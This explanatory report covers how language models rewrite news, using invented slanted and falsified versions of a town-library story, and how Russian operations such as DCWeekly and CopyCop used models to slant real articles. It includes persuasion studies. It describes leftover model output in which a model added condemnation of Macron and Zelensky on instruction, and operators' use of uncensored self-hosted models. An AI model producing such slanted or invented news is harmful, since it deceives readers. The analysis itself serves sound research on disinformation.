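# Rewriting real news with large language models: disinformation and the amplification of bias

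## What does a language model do when it rewrites a news story?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A program that can predict text can also write it. Given a news article and a request for a new version, it produces one, usually within seconds. The original is the *source article*, and the new version is a *rewrite*, regardless of its quality.

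Newspapers have long reworked agency copy, press releases and one another's stories. LLMs have made this work very fast, and they let a person publish a rewrite without reading either version closely. One worry is that a real story is a good starting point for *disinformation*, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Another is that a rewrite can favour one side of a dispute more than its source did, even if the person who requested it wanted only fresh wording.

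### How the text comes out

The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an editor pastes in an article and types "rewrite this in our house style". Article and instruction together form one long sequence of tokens, the context. From the context the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually with a little randomness, so that the likeliest token does not always win. It adds that token to the sequence, the model computes again with the longer sequence, and the loop runs until a token comes up that marks the end. If c is the context and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the rewrite, the probability of the whole rewrite is the product of all these small predictions:

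P(y₁, …, yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The formula has no separate term for facts. If a source article reports a saving of $240,000, the tokens for that figure become very likely once the model has written "will save", because they are in the context, and a good model nearly always reproduces them. But the model generates the figure in the same way that it generates "shut" rather than "close". Unless someone adds a separate check, the process doesn't compare the result with a list of facts.

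The damage from rewriting is most visible in quotations, perhaps because they are the one part of a story where even a good paraphrase is an error. Cleveland.com, a news site in Ohio, runs an "AI rewrite desk" that turns reporters' notes into articles. Its staff told the journalism review CJR (2026), in *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News*, that the model is most likely to make mistakes in quotes.

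The instruction also shifts the probabilities, and small differences in it matter. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, sorted such instructions by how much freedom they leave the model. The strictest requires only a paraphrase. The next tells the model to act as a journalist and rewrite the passage "to make it more convincing". The loosest provides a title and some related sentences and tells the model to write a news story from them. Human readers checked a sample and found that the event stayed the same in every sampled story written under the two stricter instructions, but was lost or altered in roughly one in ten written under the loosest.

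The rewrite also depends on patterns the model learned before the editor pasted anything. A model is trained on a collection of texts called its *corpus*, which for a general-purpose model includes a great deal of news. From it the model learns that councils vote and residents voice concerns. If the corpus regularly describes one kind of crowd as "rallying" and another as "rioting", the model learns that too, because the training procedure treats it like any other regularity in the text.

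This first training produces a *base model*, which only continues the text it is given. Companies then train it to follow requests, making it an *instruction-tuned model*, and this second training adds habits of its own. The *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that base models came closest to human style in English. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer instruction-tuned models were more formulaic than human news writers and used a narrower range of words and constructions. Some habits may be political. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries from nine models tended to drift toward the political centre.

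### Who rewrites news this way

Newsrooms use language models to rewrite stories because it saves labour. Reach, which publishes the Mirror, the Express and many of Britain's local papers, gave its journalists a tool called Guten so that one Reach site could quickly reuse another's story. *Reach using AI to speed up 'ripping'* (Maher, 2024) described the tool soon after its launch. The journalist pastes a story into one panel, and a second panel shows the new version with the changes highlighted. Most of the changes were swapped synonyms and rephrased passages. Reach had its staff report errors by category, and the categories included missing quotes and quotes that Guten had made up.

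Rewriting may change a newspaper more than it changes any one story. Between 2019 and 2025 the share of original content in 27 Reach papers fell from 79.7 to 56.5 per cent, according to King's College London's *Newspapers at risk of becoming 'zombie' titles as local content disappears* (2026). The researchers blame a restructuring that moved editorial work into regional and national hubs, and say the decline sped up after Guten and a central content hub arrived in 2024. The BBC's use is narrower. It began a trial of a model that puts partner reporters' stories into BBC style, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025).

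Aggregators, which rely on other people's reporting, have more to gain from AI. Patch, an American network of local sites and newsletters, expanded from 1,200 communities to more than 7,000 within months without hiring, its management told GBH (*Local Gannett owned websites are using AI to help write articles*, 2025). In many of those communities, AI produces everything, including summaries of local news gathered from other sources. About 30 outlets worldwide go further and use software for much of the editorial process, including choosing, cross-checking and writing stories. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes one in Italy, Redazione Zero, whose publisher sets the rules but doesn't approve stories before they appear.

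Content farms are at the bottom of the market. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, counts more than 3,000 that run on AI, some to earn advertising money and some to spread propaganda. Propagandists also build their own outlets around rewritten news, as the people behind the DCWeekly and CopyCop sites did.

Researchers also rewrite news, but they do it so they can tell exactly what changed. Hu and colleagues had two models produce about 56,000 items from celebrity stories that fact-checkers had labelled true or false, so that every rewrite had a known original and label.

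A propagandist and a sub-editor may well give the same model nearly the same instruction. To tell their rewrites apart, a reader has to compare each one with its source.

### One story, three rewrites

Here is a local news item from an invented town.

> The Millbrook town council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library branch in June. The closure will save $240,000 a year, according to the town's finance office. About 60 residents spoke against the plan before the vote. Mayor Dana Ortiz said the main library will open two extra evenings a week.

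A faithful *paraphrase* keeps the meaning and changes the wording. Bold type marks the new words.

> Millbrook's council **decided** on Tuesday, **by five votes to two**, to **shut** the library branch on Elm Street in June. The town's finance office **puts the saving at** $240,000 a year. **Some** 60 residents **argued** against the plan before the vote. The main library will open **on two more evenings each week**, Mayor Dana Ortiz said.

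The rewrite keeps every number, attributes each claim to the same person or office, and presents the four facts in the same order. Paraphrases can still be more or less faithful, and a strict editor might object that "shut" is slightly harsher than "close".

A slanted rewrite leaves the facts alone and works on the telling:

> About 60 residents **pleaded with** the Millbrook town council on Tuesday to **spare** the Elm Street library branch. The council **brushed them aside** and voted 5–2 to **axe** it in June. The town's finance office **claims** that this will save $240,000 a year. Mayor Dana Ortiz **offered only** two extra evenings a week at the main library.

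The rewrite also moves the residents from the third sentence to the first. A fact-checker could confirm the vote, the date, the saving, the number of speakers and the extra evenings. Yet the rewrite portrays a council that does not listen, which the source article did not do. A fact-checker might question only the phrase "brushed them aside". That phrase is untrue if the council debated the objections for two hours, so a single sentence can contain both slant and falsehood.

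The falsified rewrite needs fewer changes:

> The Millbrook town council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library branch in June. The closure will save $240,000 a year, **which will fund a pay rise for council members**, according to the town's finance office. About 60 residents spoke against the plan before the vote. Mayor Dana Ortiz said that the main library will open two **fewer** evenings a week.

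One clause is invented and one word reverses the truth. A model would normally reword the rest too, but this example keeps the original wording elsewhere so that the two changes are easy to see. The tone is as dry as before. The invented clause comes just before "according to the town's finance office", so the made-up fact appears to come from a real source, and readers in Millbrook may already have heard the true details around it. Someone who distrusts loaded language would be suspicious of the slanted version but might not question this one.

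### Where the framing sits

*Framing* is the choice of words, actors and order that steers how a reader interprets a set of facts. *Slant* is framing that consistently favours one side. The slanted Millbrook story mixes several framing techniques. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, locates framing in evaluative words, the grammatical actor, and the order and prominence of information. Each of these can tilt the library story either way.

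| Place | Source article | Tilted towards the residents | Tilted towards the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative words | The council voted 5–2 to close the branch | The council voted 5–2 to axe the branch | The council voted 5–2 to retire the branch |
| Grammatical actor | The council voted 5–2 to close the branch | Five council members voted, against two, to close the branch | The branch will close after a 5–2 vote |
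| What comes first | The vote | The 60 residents who spoke | The $240,000 saving |

Evaluative words are the easiest to catch because a reader can point to them. Replacing "according to" with "claims", for example, adds a judgment about the finance office in a single word.

A change of grammatical subject is harder to notice. "The branch will close after a 5–2 vote" contains no loaded words and nothing false, but it leaves out the people who decided to close the branch. "Five council members voted to close the branch" describes the same event and shows who is responsible.

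The order of the facts affects the story as a whole, so no single sentence reveals that it has been changed. Many readers stop after the headline and the first line, and they would think one version is about a protest and the other is about a budget measure.

A rewrite can also leave things out. Cutting the mayor's sentence from the Millbrook item makes the closure look harsher, while cutting the residents makes it look as if nobody minded. Liu's experiment forbids deletions to keep the facts fixed while the framing changes. Editors have no such rule, and neither does a model told to cut a story to three sentences. The Millbrook item has four, so one has to go, and whichever it is, somebody's side gets shorter. This can slant the story even if nobody at the desk intends it.

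### Misuse, and bias that nobody ordered

Someone who tells a model to add a pay rise to the story to make the council look corrupt, and publishes the result knowing there was no pay rise, is spreading *disinformation*. The same clause would be *misinformation*, meaning false or misleading content with no intent to deceive, if a model added it by mistake and a careless website published it. The wording may be identical in both cases, so the text alone isn't enough to tell which it is. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, use misinformation more broadly, for any false or misleading content whatever the intent, but the narrower sense is more useful for questions about intent. People who build news-writing systems have drawn a similar distinction for some years. For example, *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (2023) lists fake news outlets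 as one risk of its own method and a model's non-malicious inventions as another.

A misleading rewrite can be disinformation even if every sentence in it is true. The slanted Millbrook story would qualify if its author chose the words to make readers believe something the author knew to be false, such as that the council had refused to hear objections. If the author sincerely thinks the council behaved badly, the story is opinion presented as news, which is a different fault.

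*Bias* is a broader word than slant. It means a systematic lean for or against a side or a group, and a newspaper, a corpus or a model can have one. Bias in a rewrite may come from the source article, the corpus or the later tuning, even if the user neither asked for it nor holds the view in question. A model can also change a text's meaning when asked for only a small edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a student's essay on self-driving cars. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. Asked to correct only the grammar, a Claude model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason but left the conclusion that America was not ready. One such error in an essay doesn't show that models are biased when they rewrite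 news. But in the same study, the models' edits also moved different students' essays in a common direction, as a bias would.

Finding the person responsible for deliberate misuse, or keeping the model out of their hands, can help, but there may be no such person behind uninvited bias. An editor who notices "brushed them aside" in the rewritten library story can delete the phrase, but can't tell from one story whether the model treats every town council this way. Finding out requires comparing a few hundred rewrites with their source articles. The same comparison can show whether the rewrites are more slanted than the sources, which is *bias amplification*, or only repeat a slant that was already there.

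## How do propaganda sites use rewritten news?

In September 2023, the people behind DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, stopped copying other outlets' articles and began using a language model to rewrite them. Three months later, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site as part of a Russian influence operation. By then researchers had downloaded nearly all of its posts, so they could compare the rewrites with the originals. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes what they found, and DCWeekly is probably still the best-documented case of its kind.

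The site belonged to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who has lived in Russia since 2016. Reports on the wider system often use two overlapping names. *CopyCop* is the security company Recorded Future's name for the network of fake news sites that Dougan runs. *Storm-1516* is Microsoft's name for an operation that invents scandals, mostly about Ukrainian and Western politicians, and sometimes publishes them on Dougan's sites. Recorded Future treats the names as synonyms in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, distinguishes them in a May 2025 report from its parent body, the defence secretariat SGDSN. The French usage is more helpful here because CopyCop's sites carry mostly rewritten real news, while Storm-1516's stories are invented.

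### From copying to rewriting

Until 20 September 2023, DCWeekly copied every story word for word from one of a handful of other sites. Most came from The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, or from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The operators changed little beyond replacing the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's.

From that day on, a search for a sentence from DCWeekly found no match. Yet Wack and colleagues could often still find an original article, typically on Fox News or a Russian state outlet. The two versions had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures, and came out on the same day. One article from the first day included a disclaimer saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the text and that the opinions in it were not necessarily those of Fox News.

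When DCWeekly copied articles unchanged, it had to find outlets that already shared its slant, and those outlets cover a fairly narrow set of subjects. Once a language model could add the slant, the site could also use crime stories from mainstream outlets and Russian-language reports that the model translated. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, though that alone doesn't make a site more persuasive.

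### How a story reached the page

DCWeekly's operators used a model to do at least part of the story selection, and some articles still had a score attached. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the American tax authority got 75, with the explanation that it could affect public trust in government agencies. A report on a threat to police officers also got 75, although its explanation included the caveat that the event might have no global implications. Wack and colleagues presume that the operators published the high-scoring stories, but can't tell whether software or a person made the final choice. An editor at an honest aggregator could have written the same explanations.

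The rewriting instructions were more openly political. Notes under DCWeekly articles mentioned a "cynical tone" towards the American government and NATO, and a presentation that favoured Republicans over Democrats. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reports similar wording on newer sites. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site still contained the same short request for a conservative slant against President Emmanuel Macron's government. All reworked stories from La Croix, a French Catholic newspaper, or TV5Monde, a French-language broadcaster. The operators probably kept a separate instruction for each source.

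This kind of slant can leave the facts unchanged, as in the version of the Millbrook library story that made the council look callous. CopyCop's later French sites also removed much of what would let a reader check the facts. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 articles from 84 of these sites with 2,385 articles by human journalists at the Ouest-France press group. Quotations made up about 32 per cent of the sentences in the average Ouest-France article and 11 per cent in the average CopyCop article. One CopyCop article still contained an instruction to the model not to mention other media, which may explain part of the gap.

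The French rewrites were also gloomier than ordinary news, and became more negative towards the end. One blamed Macron's government for ignoring the theft of expensive bicycles and so worsening an "already critical economic situation". The comparison can't show how much of the gloom came from the model, because the two collections have different writers, purposes and outlets.

DCWeekly attributed its articles to invented journalists and used a professional website template that anyone can buy. CopyCop's sites later used AI-generated journalist profiles and then, probably, the identities of real reporters. In 2024, each CopyCop site seemed to upload something every 60 minutes, which suggests that software did the posting.

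The operators placed a few invented stories among these rewrites. More than a dozen, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, went through DCWeekly. The site posted 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, so a visitor was far more likely to see rewritten or copied news than an invented story. One invented story was that associates of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had spent $75 million of stolen Western aid on two yachts. Brokers involved in the yacht sales denied it. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice-president, repeated the claim when arguing against more support for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

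### What the ordinary stories are for

An article about a president's yachts would fool hardly anyone if it were the only one on a website, but it can pass for a small newsroom's exclusive after months of crime reports, technology news and celebrity items. *Narrative laundering*, which means passing a planted story through outlets that look independent until its origin is no longer visible, depends on this appearance. Each outlet has to look credible at a glance to whoever cites it next.

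A propaganda network can cite its own sites as sources. On 27 June 2025, a website posing as Armenia's Green Party accused Orano, a French nuclear company, of conspiring to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. It credited "French media reports" and linked to a two-day-old article on Courrier France 24. Recorded Future found that both sites belonged to CopyCop.

Storm-1516 also pays real outlets to publish its stories. In at least half of the 77 operations VIGINUM examined, a foreign publication ran an article after the story first appeared and before it spread on social media. The South African, a news site, admitted taking about €620 from an intermediary for an article suggesting that Germany would accept 1.9 million Kenyan workers. According to the SGDSN report, at least seven such articles carried a label such as "sponsored" or appeared in a section reserved for paid content.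 Accounts that later share the story can leave out the label.

Operators sometimes set up fake articles in advance to support one particular lie. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes a false story about Macron and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which appeared on a fake news site under a real reporter's name and photograph. To make the byline credible, the operators had already set up 91 fake articles under the same name. The story had more than a million views before the site went down later that day.

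It is hard to tell how much the 91 articles contributed. Many of those viewers may have seen only a social media post and never opened the site, so they would not have seen the earlier articles attributed to the reporter. Fake newsrooms are only one way to start a story. Of the 77 operations VIGINUM examined, 45 used throwaway social media accounts for the first publication, and at least 18 used CopyCop's sites or accounts.

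Most of the sites publish rewritten news while they are held in reserve. In April 2025, Recorded Future identified 35 new CopyCop sites aimed at Americans. By September, only six had published an original planted story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news from American and international outlets.

At that stage such a site is hard to distinguish from one that rewrites news for advertising money. In August 2023 NewsGuard identified 37 sites of the commercial kind that appeared to use chatbots to rework stories from CNN, the New York Times, Reuters and others without credit. An advertising site earns a little from each article that somebody opens, and its owner has no reason to slant a story unless the slant attracts readers. A propaganda site can work even if nearly all its articles go unread, because they only have to be there when somebody follows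 a link to the planted article and looks around.

### What the models left behind

Outsiders know much of this because the operators didn't read their own articles. The most obvious signs are stock chatbot phrases left in the text, such as "an AI language model". A February 2025 article on one American-themed site included a line from the model's output giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, which helped analysts guess which model the operators had used. In another case, the site published output saying that the text was unclear and more context was needed.

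Leftover model text appeared in planted stories too. In June 2025 a CopyCop site called Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about a huge coming attack on Ukraine, supposedly based on leaked NATO intelligence. It ended with a note from the model describing the story's tone as "objective and factual". Recorded Future had earlier described CopyCop's targeted stories as written by people, but by this point the operators were apparently running at least some of their made-up stories through a model too.

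The most detailed leftover model output is a checklist that Icard and colleagues found in a French article about Epstein and an alleged global conspiracy. In it, the model responded to each of ten editorial instructions. It wrote that it had added condemnation of Macron and Zelensky and presented Vladimir Putin favourably. One instruction concerned France's economic problems. The model wrote that the source article didn't mention them, but that it had included some criticism anyway.

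To see how common such traces were, Icard and colleagues used another model to search all 2,646 articles. It found traces on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, they were the writing model's comments on its task. In 81, mostly on one site, they were claims of expertise, typically "over 30 years of experience", and in another 42 they were stray English. These articles make up about 9 per cent of the collection, but the figure is approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgments.

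A leftover instruction is unusually good evidence of intent because it shows that someone asked for the slant in that article. But such evidence over-represents careless cases, since anyone who proofreads, or writes a simple filter for phrases like "please note", will leave fewer traces. An article with no leftover instructions may have come from the same model.

CopyCop's sites also made slips that don't depend on the model. Some images had file names in Cyrillic, which analysts matched to headlines on the Russian news site Gazeta.ru. The French sites also recycled their own text. Nearly 10 per cent of their articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 per cent for the Ouest-France group.

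### From twelve sites to three hundred

When Recorded Future first described CopyCop in May 2024, the network had twelve sites. The sites had uploaded more than 19,000 articles in total by March 2024, not counting those on DCWeekly.

Between January and September 2025 the operators set up at least 300 more sites. These included 94 aimed at Germany around its federal election and at least 141 that posed as French outlets. Some published in Turkish, Ukrainian or Swahili, which were new to the network. A model can write in these languages even if no one on the staff can read them.

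Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in finding large threats. VIGINUM gives a similar account, though it drew partly on Recorded Future's earlier reports. In May 2025, VIGINUM put the network at more than 290 sites, filled mainly with press articles that generative AI had reworded. Its total covers the whole life of the network, so the two totals don't measure quite the same thing.

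The operators also changed models. DCWeekly used GPT-3, and the first CopyCop sites also showed signs of using OpenAI's models. By 2025 the network had very likely moved to uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. No AI company can see the requests sent to a *self-hosted model* or cut off the operators' access. At a round table in Moscow that January, Dougan complained that there were no very good models "to amplify Russian news". In a later French television interview, his screen showed code for running a model locally.

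Icard and colleagues tested the Llama theory independently. Language models tend to make fewer changes when they rewrite machine-written text than when they rewrite human text, so the researchers had seven models rewrite the CopyCop and Ouest-France articles. All three suspected Llama-based models changed the CopyCop articles less than the Ouest-France ones, as expected under the Llama theory. But a model from the French company Mistral did too, by the widest margin, while Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more. The results support the Llama theory but don't rule out that the operators also used a Mistral model.

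Self-hosting the models may have made the articles sloppier. Recorded Future suggests that uncensored models follow instructions less reliably, and several pieces of leftover model text in the published articles show that the model had trouble producing the format the operators wanted.

### Who pays

In March 2024 Dougan said the new American-themed sites were his own and denied that they were part of a Russian operation. American findings contradict his denial. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, for directing and subsidising deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US election. The Treasury and the Washington Post also reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had paid for Dougan's AI servers.

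In May 2025, the French Foreign Ministry publicly blamed Russia for Storm-1516's 77 campaigns in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). In December, the European Union sanctioned Dougan for running a network of fake websites. Russia awarded him a medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*.

Yuri Khoroshenky is the main link to the GRU. In 2025 VIGINUM called him only a "potential officer" of Unit 29155, the GRU unit responsible for sabotage and political influence. In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that the files confirm the think tank financed Dougan. The files also show that Khoroshenky regularly sent proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and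 2023. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes him as a Unit 29155 officer who worked under cover as a deputy director of the think tank.

Bernhard (2026) reports in *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"* that the data include a simulation of a program Dougan built to spread disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. The data came from an anonymous source who said they were incomplete, and the journalists could check only samples, though one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in them. The data also make Dougan look less like a mastermind than the sanctions might suggest. According to Lyndell, by 2026 he was short of money and complaining about internet censorship, and the security officials he hoped to work for had tired of him.

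### Armenia, and the move to real outlets

Bloomberg counted more than 190 fabricated stories by Storm-1516 from August 2023 to April 2026, and Storm-1516 produced them at twice the rate in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. NewsGuard attributed 24 false claims to Storm-1516 in 2025, compared with 15 for the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025).

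Armenia, which held parliamentary elections in June 2026, was among its main targets. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*, published that July by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American research group, examined 45 campaigns that mostly tried to discredit the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. For a sample of 15 campaigns, it counted 475 posts on X with a total of 149.5 million views and 175,781 interactions, or about one interaction for every 850 views. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for many views. About 91 per cent of the posts were in English, so the campaigns seem to have aimed mainly at foreigners and the Armenian diaspora.

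Some of the websites behind the campaigns published articles in fluent Armenian with an occasional Russian word. The verb "stated" sometimes appeared in Russian after a quotation, and the Russian word for "headquarters", in Cyrillic letters, had a correct Armenian ending in Armenian letters. DFRLab found nothing similar at mainstream Armenian outlets. It suspects that an automated system was translating Russian text into Armenian, but has not confirmed this. The study's conclusion states more firmly that the words confirm the operators are probably Russian speakers who rely on machine translation. The more cautious claim seems right, because the words appeared on only three sites.

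Two of those three sites had web addresses that once belonged to Armenian companies. New owners registered the addresses in late 2025, perhaps because search engines tend to treat older addresses as more reliable. An old address also makes a new site look older than it is, as the rewritten articles do.

A separate group of 18 Armenian-language sites looked even more centralised. They all named their image files with the same odd selection of letters and digits, which no other site in the study used. On 13 May the same image appeared on 15 of them within 45 minutes. Several sites shared authors, and DFRLab could not find real journalists with those names.

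More than half the stories, however, first appeared at established Turkish outlets, which have real audiences and differ widely in their politics. Accounts on X then cited the stories as "Turkish media reports". DFRLab found no technical sign that one operator controlled these outlets, and it did not establish that they were knowingly taking part.

Russian operations published at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real news outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, according to NewsGuard figures in Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports an 850 per cent increase over the last year. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Russian and Iranian operations had used ChatGPT and fictitious journalists to place propaganda in media outlets around the world, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says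 Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). A real outlet already has the archive and staff that a CopyCop site has to fake, so if operators keep moving towards real outlets, they may need less rewritten filler than they did in 2024.

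## Does rewriting make disinformation more plentiful or more persuasive?

DCWeekly published far more articles after it began using a language model to rewrite stories, but Americans who read the rewritten articles found them no more convincing than the copied ones. Both results come from the same study, and later research mostly fits them. Rewriting helps propagandists publish more articles and disguise them better. There is little evidence so far that it makes individual articles more persuasive than ordinary propaganda, and most rewritten articles seem to have had few readers.

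### More articles

The earlier figure for DCWeekly's growth, 2.4 times the previous daily output, is conservative. The site's output had fallen sharply in the two months before it switched to rewriting in September 2023. Comparing the new output with those months would have shown a larger increase, so Wack and colleagues compared it with the busier period before them. The researchers also tested for a jump in the weekly totals at the date of the switch and found one.

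The slow summer still makes it harder to attribute the later rise in output to the model. The operators may have been neglecting the old system while they built the new one. They may also have changed their staff or budget, in which case output might have risen without a model. Wack and colleagues can't rule out such internal changes, and they had no comparison site that kept copying.

It is also odd that rewriting sped up the site's output, since copying and pasting is already quick and the model can't have saved much writing time. More likely, the site gained from having more stories it could use and software to help choose them.

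To see whether the site also covered a wider range of subjects, Wack and colleagues used topic modelling. This statistical method sorts the vocabulary of a collection into a set number of topics, here 28, and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. If p₁ to p₂₈ are the shares for one article, its entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and one spread evenly over all 28 scores about 3.3 (using natural logarithms). DCWeekly's average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. For an article with only two topics, that is roughly a change from a 92–8 split to an 83–17 split. The average also rose when the researchers used other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48.

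Wack and colleagues take this as evidence that the site covered more topics, but they measured how much the average article mixes topics. A site whose articles each covered a single topic would score 0, however many topics it covered overall. If a model adds a sneering remark about the government to a crime report, the report becomes partly about politics and its entropy rises. Some of the increase could therefore come from added slant. The wider choice of source outlets is better evidence that the site's range grew.

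A second test scored articles from June and October 2023 from 0 to 1 on how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted them. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The score for international news also rose, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. However, the Hamas-led attack on Israel came on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, and would have increased coverage of weapons on almost any news site. Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine and still found a sizeable increase in guns and crime. They did not control for the rest of October's news, and the operators may not have planned the change in subjects.

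### Are the rewrites more convincing?

The main early experiment on this took place in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, chose six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. They reduced each one to a thesis, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. They then used GPT-3 to write new articles on the same topics. Each prompt contained one or two sentences from the original article and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate.

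In a survey of 8,221 Americans, 24.4 per cent of those who had read nothing on a topic agreed with the propaganda's thesis. The share was 47.4 per cent among those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who had read a GPT-3 article. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles had failed to make the intended point. Without them, the GPT-3 figure was 45.6 per cent, which was no longer significantly below the figure for the original.

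GPT-3's articles reached 52.7 per cent, higher than the human propagandists' articles, when the prompts were better written and only the best of three articles on each topic was counted. That figure is probably too high, because Goldstein and colleagues chose the best articles by which ones had persuaded their respondents most. A propagandist wouldn't know this in advance, and the highest of three noisy results tends to overstate how persuasive the article would be to new readers.

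GPT-3 worked from fragments in that experiment, whereas DCWeekly's model rewrote whole articles. Wack and colleagues used much the same method to test DCWeekly's output. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and reproduced them as they had looked on the site. The 880 Americans in the final sample rated how far they agreed with an article's thesis and how credible they found the website.

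Both the copied and the rewritten articles raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). These figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so the survey is good evidence against a large difference in credibility but doesn't rule out a small one. Respondents were no less willing to share the rewritten articles.

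The survey didn't compare rewrites with their own source articles, so it can't rule out that rewriting adds persuasive force. The copied articles came from outlets already arguing a case, while the later ones drew on a broader range of material. So a model could turn that broader material into articles about as persuasive as professional partisan writing. How much persuasive force it added to any particular Fox News report is unknown, because nobody in the survey read the Fox News version.

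Measuring that would require an experiment that varies how an event is told while keeping the event the same. *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which uses model-written versions of real articles that are neutral or extreme in sentiment and balanced or one-sided in framing. In the Millbrook library story, "brushed them aside" would make the sentiment more extreme, while leaving out the $240,000 saving would make the framing more one-sided. The experiment also examines how readers respond when told that a model was involved.

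About 180 Americans took part, plus 45 in a baseline group. The design can separate the effect of an angry tone from the effect of leaving out one side, which the DCWeekly survey can't do. But with about 45 readers for each combination, it could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of around 0.6 standard deviations.

### The same claim in different words

Many paraphrases of a claim might be more useful to a propagandist than one. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. If twenty accounts post the same sentence, a reader may well suspect that one person is behind them, but if each words the claim differently, the accounts could look like twenty people who agree.

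In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 1,200 Americans, using social media posts instead of news articles. The posts came from two real disinformation campaigns. One used the hashtag #StopTheSteal and was about the 2020 presidential election. The other promoted *Plandemic*, a video falsely claiming that an elite was using the coronavirus to gain money and power. ChatGPT paraphrased the posts, which made their vocabulary 44 per cent more varied and reduced their similarity in meaning by about 7 per cent.

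Participants saw ten posts for each campaign. For one group, seven of the posts repeated a campaign message word for word, and for another, seven paraphrased it. A control group saw no repeated message. The table gives the estimated differences between the groups, with p-values in brackets. Each row has its own scale, so the sizes are comparable only within a row.

| Outcome | Identical posts vs control | Paraphrases vs control | Paraphrases vs identical posts |
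|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.006 (0.939) | 0.133 (0.091) | 0.109 (0.095) |
| Perceived agreement among other people | 1.200 (0.112) | 1.727 (0.022) | 0.527 (0.487) |
| Willingness to share | −0.187 (under 0.001) | −0.055 (0.341) | 0.083 (0.075) |

Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the exact claim or in two broader claims that Dash and colleagues measured. Paraphrases did make people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's story, while identical posts had no significant effect on this. This result most supports the worry about paraphrasing, but the direct comparison of the two groups in the last column weakens it, because the difference was small and well within what chance could produce.

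The evidence in favor of paraphrasing is somewhat stronger for sharing. Identical posts made people less willing to share, and paraphrased posts seem to have avoided most of that drop, though the direct comparison between the two was again not statistically significant.

Paraphrases increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats (p = 0.046). Dash and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and they tested both party and prior familiarity for every outcome. With that many tests, one result just under 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

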